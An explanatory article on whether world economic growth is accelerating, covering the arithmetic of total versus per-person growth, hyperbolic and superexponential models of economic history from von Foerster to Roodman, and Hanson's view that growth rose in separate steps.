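# Is world economic growth accelerating? Total output, population and output per person

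## Total output, output per person and what acceleration means

World output, also called world GDP or gross world product, is the value of all the goods and services that people produce in a year, adjusted for inflation. It has grown much faster in the past two centuries than in any earlier age, and researchers disagree about what sort of speed-up that was. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes two conflicting trends. Output per person in the most productive countries has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. But the growth rate of world output has risen over 10,000 years. In the series Davidson used, it first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Extending the steady trend gives world growth of 2% or 3% a year in 2100, while extending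 the rising one gives 30% a year within a few decades and, under one simple equation that fits the data well, infinite output by 2047.

Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some arises because people use the same words to mean different things. "Growth" can refer to total output or output per person, and "acceleration" has at least three meanings.

### Measuring output

A country's GDP is the value its producers add in a year, which is what they earn from sales minus what they pay other producers for materials. This way, the flour in a loaf of bread is counted only once. World output is the sum of every country's GDP. Adding countries together requires a common unit, and comparing years requires adjusting for rising prices. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, which covers the years 1 to 2025, therefore uses international dollars at 2021 prices. One of these dollars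 buys what one US dollar bought in the United States in 2021, whatever the country or year.

That unit is adjusted for inflation and for price differences between countries. The inflation adjustment puts every year in constant prices, so a higher figure means more goods and services, not just higher prices. The adjustment for price differences between countries is called purchasing power parity (PPP). Suppose a haircut costs the equivalent of $30 in Chicago and $5 in Dhaka. Market exchange rates would count the Chicago haircut as six times as much output, though the work is the same. PPP rates convert local money according to what it buys at home. The price data come from the International Comparison Program, which collects the prices of thousands of items in occasional rounds, the latest in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run*. Nobody ran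 such a survey in 1820 or in the year 1, so researchers calculate the older figures by working backwards from modern ones using estimated growth rates.

The conversion affects the growth rate as well as the level. PPP gives poorer countries more weight than market exchange rates do, so world growth is higher under PPP whenever poorer countries are growing faster than rich ones. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *World Economic Outlook* (2026) includes a separate table of forecasts at market exchange rates.

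### Population growth plus growth per person

Total output equals population times output per person, and this ties three growth rates together. If population grows by 1% in a year and output per person by 2%, total output becomes 1.01 × 1.02 = 1.0302 times what it was, a rise of 3.02%. The stray 0.02 is the product of two small rates and at ordinary speeds one can ignore it. That leaves a rule of thumb:

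growth of total output ≈ growth of population + growth of output per person

Recent figures fit it well. World population grows by about 0.9% a year, with 132 million births and 63 million deaths, according to Our World in Data. Output per person has risen by roughly 2% a year since 1994, interrupted only by the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the pandemic of 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Growth of global GDP per capita has been remarkably steady*. Together these give 2.9%, close to the 3.1% that the IMF forecasts for world growth in 2026, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

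The rule is arithmetic, so it holds whatever makes economies grow, even if the additional people caused each person to produce more. Splitting a growth rate into these two parts therefore does not show what caused either of them.

### Three things people call acceleration

In its loosest sense, acceleration means larger yearly additions. World output per person was a little over $11,000 in 1994 and about $21,000 in 2024. Growth of 2% adds $220 to the smaller figure and $420 to the larger, so the yearly gain has nearly doubled while the percentage rate has not changed. The yearly addition can also hold steady while the percentage falls. World population did roughly this between 1961 and 2016, when it rose in almost a straight line, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The World's Population Hasn't Grown Exponentially for at Least Half a Century*. Today's yearly addition of 69 million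 people would have been 2.2% of the 1961 population but is less than 1% of the present one.

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. Its doubling time is also constant, and is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate: 70 years at 1%, 35 years at 2%, and a little over 23 years at 3%. (The 70 comes from the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.69.) People often describe exponential growth as accelerating because of how it looks on a chart. Something that grows by 2% a year for 350 years doubles ten times and ends at 1,024 times its starting size. On an ordinary axis, where each step up adds the same amount, the final 35 years fill half the height of the chart, while the first 175 years reach only 3% of it. A reader would see a long flat stretch and then a take-off around year 300, even though the growth rate never changed. If the chart ended at year 175 and were stretched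 to the same height, a similar take-off would appear around year 125.

A logarithmic axis removes the illusion because it gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A constant percentage rate then makes a straight line, a faster constant rate makes a steeper straight line, and only a rising rate makes the line bend upwards. The economist Menzie Chinn drew US output per person since 1947 both ways in *Per Capita GDP Doing Just Fine, Linearly, since 1947*, on the blog Econbrowser. A straight line through the ordinary chart implies a gain of about $40 every quarter (in 2012 dollars), so the percentage rate falls as incomes rise. Chinn thought that exponential growth described the series better. The two descriptions are close enough to argue about over seven decades, but they differ clearly over millennia.

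The dispute over world growth is about whether the percentage growth rate is rising, and the long-run estimates show that it has risen. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), another study for Open Philanthropy, uses a series for total output that starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. That is a 46,000-fold increase, or about fifteen and a half doublings. At a constant growth rate, each doubling would have taken about 775 years, but the latest took 19, from 2000 to 2019.

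Growth is called superexponential when its rate rises as the quantity gets larger, but only some kinds of it reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose the growth rate doubles each time the economy doubles, from 1% a year during one doubling to 2% during the next, then 4% and 8%. The doublings take about 70, 35, 17 and 9 years, and the total never exceeds 140 years, however many are added. This is a stepwise version of hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate is proportional to the level. Because infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, the equation gives an infinite value at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. Suppose instead that each doubling adds one percentage point to the rate, so that it goes from 1% to 2%, 3% and 4%. The doublings then take about 70, 35, 23 and 17 years. They also keep getting shorter, but their sum has no limit, so the quantity never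 becomes infinite. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on AI systems that help to build better AI systems, uses growth of this second type to show that superexponential growth need not lead to a singularity. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers who use equations with a singularity generally expect them to stop matching reality before then.

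Authors use these names inconsistently, and some call all superexponential growth hyperbolic. The difference came up when the researcher Ben Garfinkel examined what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). In a comment on the paper, Roodman objected that strict proportionality was irrelevant. In the family of equations under discussion, a growth rate that rises less than in proportion to output still sends output to infinity, only later.

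### Two worked examples

If each person in a population of 10 million produces $1,000 a year, total output is $10 billion. If the population then grows by 1% a year and output per person stays the same, after 70 years there are 20 million people producing $20 billion. After 210 years there are 80 million people producing $80 billion, and the yearly addition has risen from $100 million to about $800 million. Total output has grown exponentially for two centuries, but each person still produces $1,000 a year. Roodman's series starts with something close to this, since its figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a figure for bare subsistence.

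In the next example people do get richer, at an unvarying 1% a year, while population growth climbs from nothing to 2%.

| Population growth | Growth of output per person | Growth of total output | Doubling time of total output | Doubling time of output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1.0% | 70 years | 70 years |
| 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 46 years | 70 years |
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% | 35 years | 70 years |
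| 1.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 28 years | 70 years |
| 2% | 1% | 3.0% | 23 years | 70 years |

Total output accelerates by any definition. Its growth rate triples, and its line bends upwards on a logarithmic axis. But a typical person's income takes as long to double at the end as it did at the beginning. Extending the curve for total output would give doubling times of 15 years and then 10, but these would occur only if population growth kept rising well past 2% or output per person started growing faster than it had before.

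Growth in total output can also slow just because population growth slows. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind Roodman's study. If output per person had grown at exactly that average in both decades, growth in total US output would have fallen from about 4.6% to 2.4% a year, even though living standards rose just as fast. Averages across countries can mislead in a related way, through the composition effect: as fast-growing economies come to make up more of the total, average growth can rise even if growth doesn't rise in any single country.

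### The Malthusian economy and the demographic transition

For most of history the world seems to have been nearer to the example in which nobody gets richer. The usual explanation goes back to the English economist Thomas Malthus. If irrigation doubles the grain a valley can grow, families eat better for a while and more of their children survive. After some generations, twice as many people share twice the grain, so each eats about as well as their ancestors did. In a Malthusian economy, better technology increases the population but brings little lasting rise in output per person, so nearly all growth in total output is population growth.

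Estimates for the period before 1800 show population growing about four times as fast as income per person, though both grew very slowly. HumanProgress' *Global income is rising* gives average world income as $800 a head in the year 1, an estimate by the economic historian Angus Maddison, and about $1,140 in 1800, both in 2011 dollars. That is growth of 0.02% a year. A paper by the economist Brad De Long on the Equitable Growth site puts world population at 170 million in the year 1 and 720 million in 1750, which is growth of about 0.08% a year.

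Economies left this pattern through the demographic transition. Death rates fall as a country develops and birth rates fall only later, so population grows very fast in between and then slows. Davidson dates the change to about 1880, after which higher output went with fewer children instead of more. Devpolicy's *Explaining growth from the dawn of humanity* (2022) reports that output per person has risen 14-fold worldwide and 20-fold in most of the developed world since the early nineteenth century, while fertility declined. World population growth peaked at 2.3% in 1963, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The United Nations (2024) expects world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. At that point population growth will be zero, and world output can grow only as fast as output per person.

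### Three readings of the record

On one reading, growth has sped up continuously as the economy has become larger. More people and more output lead to more new ideas, which lead to still more output and people. In this view, which Roodman's model reflects, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are fluctuations around a single curve. Holden Karnofsky, whose argument about this century draws on the same feedback loop, called the data "a reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" in *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes.

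Others think growth has sped up in a few separate steps. The economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of world output as a sum of exponential terms, each growing at its own constant rate. A faster-growing term starts small but eventually makes up most of the total, so the overall growth rate jumps and then stays roughly level until the next jump.

Another view, the closest to standard growth forecasting, is that output per person sped up once, with industrialisation, and has risen at a steady rate in the leading economies ever since. On this view, world output grew faster than output per person in those economies because population was growing and poorer countries were catching up, and both effects are temporary. Roodman, who describes this view before challenging it, takes it to imply world growth of 2.5% a year or less by the end of the century.

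These readings differ partly over evidence, since telling a smooth curve from a series of steps requires good figures for the distant past, and partly over how much of the rise in world growth was population growth of the kind shown in the table above. Whether to subtract population growth at all is a harder question. If more people meant more inventors, subtracting it also removes what drove the rise in growth. The answer also matters for the future, because Davidson's case for explosive growth rests on AI systems doing the work that additional people once did, so that higher output would again lead to more workers and more ideas.

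## The view that growth has sped up continuously with the size of the economy

On this view a single rule covers the whole of economic history: the larger the economy, the higher its growth rate. The industrial revolution then needs no separate cause, because a curve that follows the rule stays nearly flat for most of its length and rises steeply at the end. In its simplest form the rule is

growth rate = s × y^B

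Here y is the size of the economy (or of the population), s is a constant that sets the pace of growth, and B is the scale exponent, which sets how strongly growth responds to size. Growth is exponential when B is 0 and hyperbolic when B is 1. When B is between 0 and 1, the growth rate rises less than in proportion to size. For example, when B is 0.5, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 41%, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41.

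### Solving the equation

The growth rate is the yearly change in y divided by y. Multiplying both sides by y therefore gives an equation for the change itself, which mathematicians write as dy/dt:

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

The easiest way to solve it is to follow y^(−B), which is 1 divided by y^B, instead of y. This quantity shrinks as the economy grows. By the chain rule of calculus it changes at a rate of −B × y^(−B−1) × dy/dt. Putting in the expression for dy/dt makes every y cancel, which leaves −sB, a constant. So y^(−B) falls by the same amount each year:

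y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

where y₀ is the size at the start and t is the number of years since then. Raising both sides to the power −1/B gives the size of the economy:

y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

If B is above 0, the expression in brackets falls in a straight line and must reach zero, and at that moment y is infinite. The time until then is

t = y₀^(−B) / (sB) = 1 / (B × present growth rate)

The second form follows from the first because the present growth rate is s × y₀^B. It is useful for checking published dates because it requires only B and that rate.

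If an economy is growing by 1% a year and B is 0.5, the formula gives a singularity in 1 / (0.5 × 0.01) = 200 years. The doublings are as follows.

| Doubling | Growth rate at its start | Years it takes | Years then left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% | 59 | 141 |
| 2nd | 1.4% | 41 | 100 |
| 3rd | 2.0% | 29 | 71 |
| 4th | 2.8% | 21 | 50 |
| 5th | 4.0% | 15 | 35 |
| 6th | 5.7% | 10 | 25 |

In the model, each doubling of output takes about 71% as long as the one before. After twenty doublings, the economy is about a million times its original size, and output becomes infinite ten weeks later.

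### Why size might raise the growth rate

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot applied this equation to world population in 1960. They began by noting that exponential growth leaves out the effects people have on one another. If two villages each grow by 1% a year, their combined population also grows by 1% a year, whether or not the villagers ever meet. But real people compete for land, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. The number of such contacts depends on how many people there are, so the growth rate should depend on it too.

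Roodman illustrates the feedback with an economy that has four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. The inputs and output all start at 1 unit. Suppose one generation's investment adds 1 unit to every input. Twice as many workers, with twice the machines and skills, produce twice as much. Doubling the level of technology doubles output again, since everyone can use the same idea at once, so output is now 4. If investment rises in line with output, the next generation adds 4 units to every input, raising each from 2 to 6 and output to 6 × 6 = 36. One more round gives 42 × 42 = 1,764, so output has multiplied by 4, then by 9, then by 49.

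Textbook growth models avoid this outcome by assumption. In economist Robert Solow's 1950s model, technology improves at a constant rate set outside the model, which holds the economy to steady growth. When Roodman let output feed back into every input, steady growth practically disappeared, and the model economies either exploded or decayed. The best theoretical argument for the continuous view is probably that accelerating growth follows from treating all the inputs alike, while constant growth needs a special assumption about some of them.

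Discoveries may get harder to make, but a larger economy can also spend more on looking for them. Using US data for 1930 to 2015 from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, Roodman calculates that each time technology doubled, the same spending produced about an eighth as much advance as before. In Roodman's example economy, the advance would have to fall to about one five-hundredth with each doubling to remove the tendency to explode. The other numbers in that example are illustrative choices, not estimates, and only the historical record can show whether the world has followed such a path.

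### Fits to world population

Researchers tried the equation on population first because they had rough figures for the past two thousand years. In *Doomsday* (1960), published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot found that the best-fitting curve had B at about 1 and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, according to the physicist Victor Yakovenko in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025).

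That date had passed by December 2026, and the curve had become inaccurate well before then. The 1960 curve amounts to dividing about 180 billion by the number of years left. For 1960 this gives 2.7 billion people, close to the actual 3 billion, but for November 2025, with one year left, it gives 180 billion, when the population was a little over 8 billion. The curve also fits the distant past poorly, giving about 90 million people in the year 1, roughly half of De Long's estimate. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that it gives a population of one nearly 200 billion years ago (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025, *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*), which is more than ten times the age of the universe.

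In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer took each interval in a population series that reaches back a million years and tested how well the population at its start predicted the growth rate during it. This tests the rule directly, without guessing a singularity date. Roodman reports that in one version, which stops in 1960, B was 1.22 with a standard error of 0.112. (The true value should usually lie within two standard errors of the estimate.) Another version gave 1.03. Over most of the record, the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population, as Kremer's theory that more people produce more ideas had predicted. But stopping in 1960 leaves out the decades that fit the rule worst, because fertility fell worldwide just afterwards.

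Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, later gave a date of 2052, plus or minus 10 years, which they presented as applying to both population and the economy. For population, the plain equation gave about 2078. Adding oscillations that get faster as the singularity approaches moved the best fit to 2056. They got the range around 2052 by refitting after dropping a few observations from either end, though a series ending in 1970 gave a clearly different answer. The oscillations add three parameters to a curve that already had four, and there were few observations to constrain them, so a closer fit was likely whether or not the oscillations are real.

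The evidence on output is weaker still. Johansen and Sornette did not estimate a date from world GDP, but fixed the singularity at 2040, 2050 and 2060 in turn and found that the fit looked satisfactory each time. They also fitted the logarithm of GDP instead of GDP itself, so their curve differs from the one above. Their only economic estimate close to 2052 was 2053, which came from the Dow Jones share index extended back to 1790.

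These dates all depend heavily on when the data stop. Bellina and colleagues note that Charlemagne, fitting the curve to population data up to the year 800, would have expected the singularity in 300 years. Napoleon, with a thousand more years of data, would have expected it in about 30. Andrey Korotayev's earlier fit to economic data put the singularity in 2005.

Yakovenko's refit of the population record, with data up to 2023, is hard to reconcile with a single curve for all of history. Under hyperbolic growth, 1 divided by population falls in a straight line, as y^(−B) does in the solution above. From about 1800 to 2000 the data lie close to such a line, which would reach zero in 2030, four years after the date predicted in 1960. Before 1700, though, population followed a much slower curve, with a singularity in 3130. Had that curve continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today.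 The line became about four times steeper around 1693, a change Yakovenko attributes to the industrial revolution and the burning of fossil fuels.

Since 2000 the points have bent away from the line, and Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak. In the new formula, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030, then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The symmetrical fall comes from the formula Yakovenko chose, which contains no information about ages or birth rates. The peak already looks too low. The World Bank series used for the fit stood at 8.06 billion in mid-2023, and if it has grown since then at the present rate of 69 million a year, it passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025.

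### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman fitted his model to output instead of population because he considered output a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate. His technical paper, dated June 2020, appeared on a preprint server only in May 2026, but its estimates are not new and its data end in 2019.

Its main advance is how it handles chance events, such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. When growth depends on size, the effects of a shock get larger over time. If a plague destroys 20% of the output of the economy in the table, which is 200 years from its singularity, the smaller economy grows more slowly and its singularity moves to about 224 years away. After 150 years it is 54% smaller than it would have been without the plague. Under exponential growth the gap would still be 20%.

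Kremer's method predicts growth over an interval from the population at the start and treats the rest as a separate random error, so a shock early in the interval has no effect on growth later in it. This may matter little over ten years, but the first two figures in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart. The method is also likely to understate how much history could have differed from its average path.

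Roodman therefore built the shocks into the equation itself. In each instant, output changes for three reasons:

change in output = s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y + a random shock

The first term is the feedback from the size of output, Y. The second is a constant rate of gain or loss, δ, which allows for the decay of knowledge and equipment. The shocks get larger as output grows, and Roodman chose their exact form partly so that the equation could be solved. Y^(−B) then follows a random process that mathematicians already understood and financial economists use. It now varies randomly instead of falling in a straight line as before, and if Y^(−B) reaches zero, output becomes infinite.

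The solution gives a probability distribution for output at any later date, given output at an earlier one, whether the gap is ten years or five thousand. Roodman then used maximum likelihood to find the values of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks that make the actual record most probable. To test the method, Roodman generated artificial histories from the model and tried to recover the value of B used to produce them. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 with Kremer's method. The test was biased towards the new method, since the histories came from its own equation.

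Roodman's preferred series starts in 10,000 BCE and has one figure per decade after 1950, so that short booms and slumps do not distort the long-run estimate. The oldest figures count about a third as much as modern ones because they are more uncertain. The resulting estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output has, on average, raised the growth rate by a little under half. The section on how researchers made the figures covers what happens when the figures change.

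Starting from output in 2019, half of the model's possible futures explode by 2047, with a standard error of 8 years on that date. The chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. That near-certainty depends on the equation being right, and the formula derived earlier gives reason to doubt it. Leaving out the shocks, a singularity 28 years after 2019 with B at 0.55 would require growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but output had grown by only about 3.7% a year since 2000. At 3.7%, the formula puts the singularity near 2070. The fitted curve passes close to the level of output in 2019 but is much steeper there than the actual path of the world economy.

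The model fits the long-run data well. Most of the actual figures since 10,000 BCE fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated ones. The timing of take-off varies enormously between simulations. In one of the twenty that Roodman plotted, output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it has still not done so by 5000 CE. Roodman also fitted a version in which the size of the economy has no effect on its growth rate, using a longer series that starts in 1 million BCE, and a statistical test firmly rejected that version. This is good evidence against constant exponential growth over the whole of history, but not against a series of exponential periods, each faster than the last, because the test did not include that alternative.

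The model also has trouble with the longer series. Starting from 1 million BCE, it gives a 98% chance that humanity never takes off. Roodman suggests that the model may be too simple to hold a population near subsistence for so long, and that the arrival of language probably changed how growth worked. Both explanations are reasonable, but the second implies that the rule governing growth can change.

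### The failed checks, and the claim that there was no take-off

Roodman also tested whether the model could have predicted the industrial revolution. For each date from 1600 onwards, Roodman fitted the model only to earlier figures, simulated many paths forward and compared them with what happened. With the model fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and in 1913 was also higher than in more than 90% of the simulations for each date, even though the earlier data by then included some of the speed-up. Output at all four dates since 1990 was low compared with the simulations.

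If the model were right, the fourteen percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no long runs of high or low ones. The chance that any given three in a row would all exceed the 90th percentile is one in a thousand. Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past. A formal test of whether the percentiles are evenly spread did not reject the preferred version of the model, but Roodman warns that this may only be because there are so few data points. The test did reject the versions with yearly figures after 1950.

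Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years*, takes the continuous view much further. The paper argues that there was no stagnation before the industrial revolution and no take-off during it, and that the revolution had "absolutely no impact" on the path of growth. This is partly right, because a hyperbolic curve looks like a long stagnation followed by an explosion even though no point on it separates the two.

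But the stronger claim fails on the evidence. Roodman's three high results in a row are what a take-off would produce, and Yakovenko's population curve becomes four times steeper at about the right time. Nielsen also accepts two major transitions from one hyperbolic curve to another in the past two million years, so even on this account a single curve doesn't cover everything. And even if output had stayed exactly on its old curve through the nineteenth century, that would not show that steam power and factories made no difference, because without them growth might have fallen below the curve.

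### What an infinite value means

These curves reach infinity at a finite date. Solow joked about the difference between a quantity passing every limit eventually and doing so "before Christmas". Researchers who fit the curves do not take the infinity literally, but they draw different conclusions from it.

Johansen and Sornette treat the singularity as a sign of an approaching change of regime. They compare it to a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster as it settles. An idealised coin would wobble infinitely fast at the end, but friction stops a real one just before that. They argue that the slowdown in population growth since 1970 likewise means humanity has already entered the transition, some 80 years before the calculated date. Because they count both faster and slower growth as signs of the change, little evidence could count against their prediction.

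Bellina and colleagues think the date at which these models reach infinity means much less. The models reach it only because they treat time as continuous, with each gain feeding into the next without delay. If the same model moves forward in yearly steps, it never reaches infinity and can run past that date. The equations also contain no limit on land, energy or anything else, so the date cannot indicate when such a limit will take hold. This seems a decisive objection to using it as a forecast of a slowdown.

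Roodman accepts the point about time steps but notes that it only replaces infinity with very large numbers. The line Roodman fitted to the record reaches $500 trillion in 2037, nearly seven times the output of 2019. Two other omissions from the model are more important. It holds people's investment rates fixed or ties them mechanically to technology, although people change what they do when circumstances change. It also ignores the fact that production uses up natural resources.

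Roodman added to the simulated economy a stock of resources that nature slowly replenishes and production depletes. The extra resources bring the explosion forward by about a thousand years, but as output rises rapidly, the stock collapses and output falls to almost nothing. Roodman does not offer this as a prediction, but it answers the objection that a theory of accelerating growth must be wrong because it implies infinite output, since growth in this version accelerates in the same way without output ever becoming infinite.

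Roodman concludes that the infinity is a symptom of instability. In another pair of simulations, the two economies start with the same population and differ by only about 0.3% in their other inputs. One stays poor for good, while the other stagnates for a long time and then explodes. If the world economy works at all like this, it has no natural steady growth rate, and a long period of steady growth could end in a surge in output, most plausibly because of AI, or in a crash because growth had destroyed something it depended on. This claim is much weaker than a prediction of an explosion in 2047, and the failed checks count less against it. One might expect an unstable system to produce a sudden industrial revolution, which is hard to fit with a smooth curve.

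## The view that growth changed in a few separate steps

Historians often describe the past as a sequence of eras in which people foraged for a very long time, then farmed, then industrialised. The world growth rate may have had no upward trend within each era. If so, it rose only a few times, by a large amount each time, and a single curve fitted to the whole record combines periods in which growth worked differently.

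### Hanson's sum of exponentials

Nobody had formally fitted this idea to world output until Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, did so, with revisions in 2000. The model treats output as several parts that grow side by side, each at its own constant rate:

output = a₁ × 2^(t/d₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/d₂) + a₃ × 2^(t/d₃) + …

Here t is the year, each d is the doubling time of one part, and each a sets that part's starting size. Hanson calls the parts growth modes.

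Hanson took De Long's estimates of world output and replaced the oldest ones with figures based on genetic evidence, which suggests that about 10,000 people were alive two million years ago. This gave him 54 data points, and the best fit to them used four modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Largest part of output from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BCE |
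| Farming | 860 years | 0.08% | 4700 BCE |
| No clear meaning | 58 years | 1.2% | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | 1903 |

The average error with four modes was 1.8%, against 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This comparison is weaker than it looks because four modes have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three, and extra numbers nearly always bring a curve closer to the data. The simplest step view, with three eras and one growth rate for each, does not fit the record. Its three modes fit visibly much worse than four. The mode with a 58-year doubling time seems to be there only because the move from farming to industry was too gradual for a plain sum of three.

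Hanson therefore tried a second formula, which lets each transition be fast or slow. If x is the old mode and y the new one, then

output = (x^c + y^c)^(1/c)

In this version, the growth rate of output is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y, where the weight on y, the new mode, is y^c / (x^c + y^c). When c is 1, output is the plain sum of x and y. When c is large, the weight moves from almost 0 to almost 1 very quickly, and when c is close to 0, the change takes centuries. Three modes are enough, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. The average error is 1.7% with the same number of adjustable values.

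The fitted c is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson interprets this to mean that farming replaced hunting because both needed the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other because better farming freed workers for industry. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025) gives some support to the first claim. It models farmers whose presence harms the foragers around them, and reproduces most of the rise and fall in archaeological dates for both groups in Denmark, Japan and Iberia. The second claim is harder to accept literally, because the fitted transition to industry reaches its midpoint only in 2020. Much of the twentieth-century economy, including its factories, would then belong to the "old" mode, as Hanson acknowledges.

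Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-mode sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output actually grew 37-fold. The second formula, which Hanson prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in about 2060. Neither formula fits growth since 2000 well. The sum implies that output would double in about 15 years from 2000, and the second formula implies 13 or 14, but in Roodman's series it took 19. A hyperbola would have missed by more.

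### How separate steps can look like one curve

Suppose a farming sector worth 99 units grows by 0.1% a year and an industrial sector worth 1 unit grows by 3%. The whole economy grows by about 0.13%. After 160 years the two sectors are about the same size and the economy grows by about 1.55%, and after another 160 years it grows by 2.97%. Each sector's growth rate stays constant, but the total growth rate rises because the faster-growing sector keeps gaining share. This composition effect occurs in any sum of exponentials with different rates, and it makes total growth rise smoothly even though the underlying change came in separate steps.

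The same thing happens in Hanson's four-mode fit. These growth rates follow from its rounded doubling times and transition dates.

| Year | Growth of output per year in the fitted sum |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 0.001% |
| 5000 BCE | 0.04% |
| 1 | 0.08% |
| 1000 | 0.08% |
| 1500 | 0.16% |
| 1700 | 0.5% |
| 1800 | 0.9% |
| 1900 | 2.6% |
| 2000 | 4.5% |

Between 1500 and 2000, output in the fitted sum grows about 800-fold and its growth rate rises about 28-fold. A single superexponential curve with a scale exponent of 0.5 would show the same rise in growth rate for that increase in output, since the square root of 800 is about 28. Roodman's estimate of the exponent, B, was 0.55. It would be hard to tell the two models apart using only data from those five centuries.

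The two models differ on either side of that period. In the fitted sum, output more than doubles between the years 1 and 1000 while the growth rate stays at 0.08%. In the single curve, with B at 0.55, the rate would have risen by about half. In the future, growth levels off at 4.7% a year in the sum but keeps rising in the single curve. Past data can therefore distinguish the models only if they are accurate enough to show whether growth was speeding up before about 1500.

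### Garfinkel's regression and the replies

Garfinkel examined that earlier period in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found little sign of a steady acceleration. One test used a standard series for world population starting in 10,000 BCE and fitted the equation

population growth rate = a × P^b

where P is population and b plays the same part as B. With data up to 1700, the interval for b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. Since 0 means exponential growth, the test could not rule out that growth had no upward trend before the industrial revolution. As Garfinkel added later data points, b did not become clearly greater than 0 until about 1750.

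The interval is very wide. If population rises 100-fold, a b of 0.5 means the growth rate rises tenfold, while a b of −0.2 means it falls by 60%. The result also depends on how the data points are weighted. When Garfinkel weighted each point by the length of time it covered, b was greater than 0 for most of the record, but mainly because of a single point for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Farming began at roughly that time, so someone who thinks growth changed in steps would expect a jump there anyway.

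More generally, this equation gives a positive b whenever growth has risen once and stayed high, which supports Garfinkel's view. A population that did not grow before 1700 and then grew by a steady 2% would pass the test for superexponential growth. Fits that include the industrial revolution, as Kremer's and Roodman's do, therefore cannot show by themselves that growth was accelerating before it.

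Roodman made two objections. Garfinkel accepted the one mentioned earlier, that a singularity requires only that b be above 0, not that it equal 1. The interval up to 1700 excludes 1 but includes most of the values between 0 and 0.5. The interval is therefore evidence against Kremer's version of the continuous view, but little evidence for or against Roodman's.

The other objection was about what counts as a good fit. Any curve fits any record, even the Manhattan skyline in Roodman's example, if the gaps between them are called errors. A real test has to specify how the errors should behave. For instance, a figure above the curve should not make the next one more likely to be above it. Garfinkel, who had assumed ordinary random errors instead of shocks that feed into later growth, conceded this too. The objection applies at least as much to Hanson, who noticed that the main errors in the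 four-mode fit were swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Errors in long runs are a sign that the model is missing something, so an average error of 1.8% is not a proper test of it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, used simpler arithmetic. Suppose output grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the 10,000 years before that, it would have multiplied by five once every 1,700 years, or 5.9 times over:

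5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

World population grew about 43-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, from about 4 million to 170 million on the estimates given earlier. If it had grown at the faster rate, only 13,000 people would have been alive in 10,000 BCE, and nobody thinks the number was that low.

This is a good argument against one constant growth rate from 10,000 BCE to 1700. It is a much weaker argument against Hanson's model, in which farming becomes the largest part of the economy only in 4700 BCE. In that model, output grows about 45-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, then between six- and sevenfold by 1700. Hanson chose the modes to match figures like these, so the fit is not independent evidence, but it shows that a late step at farming can account for the difference. The argument also depends on the population in the year 1. Christiano noted that if output only doubled between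 the year 1 and 1500, the implied growth over the previous 10,000 years would be about 100-fold, which is much easier to believe.

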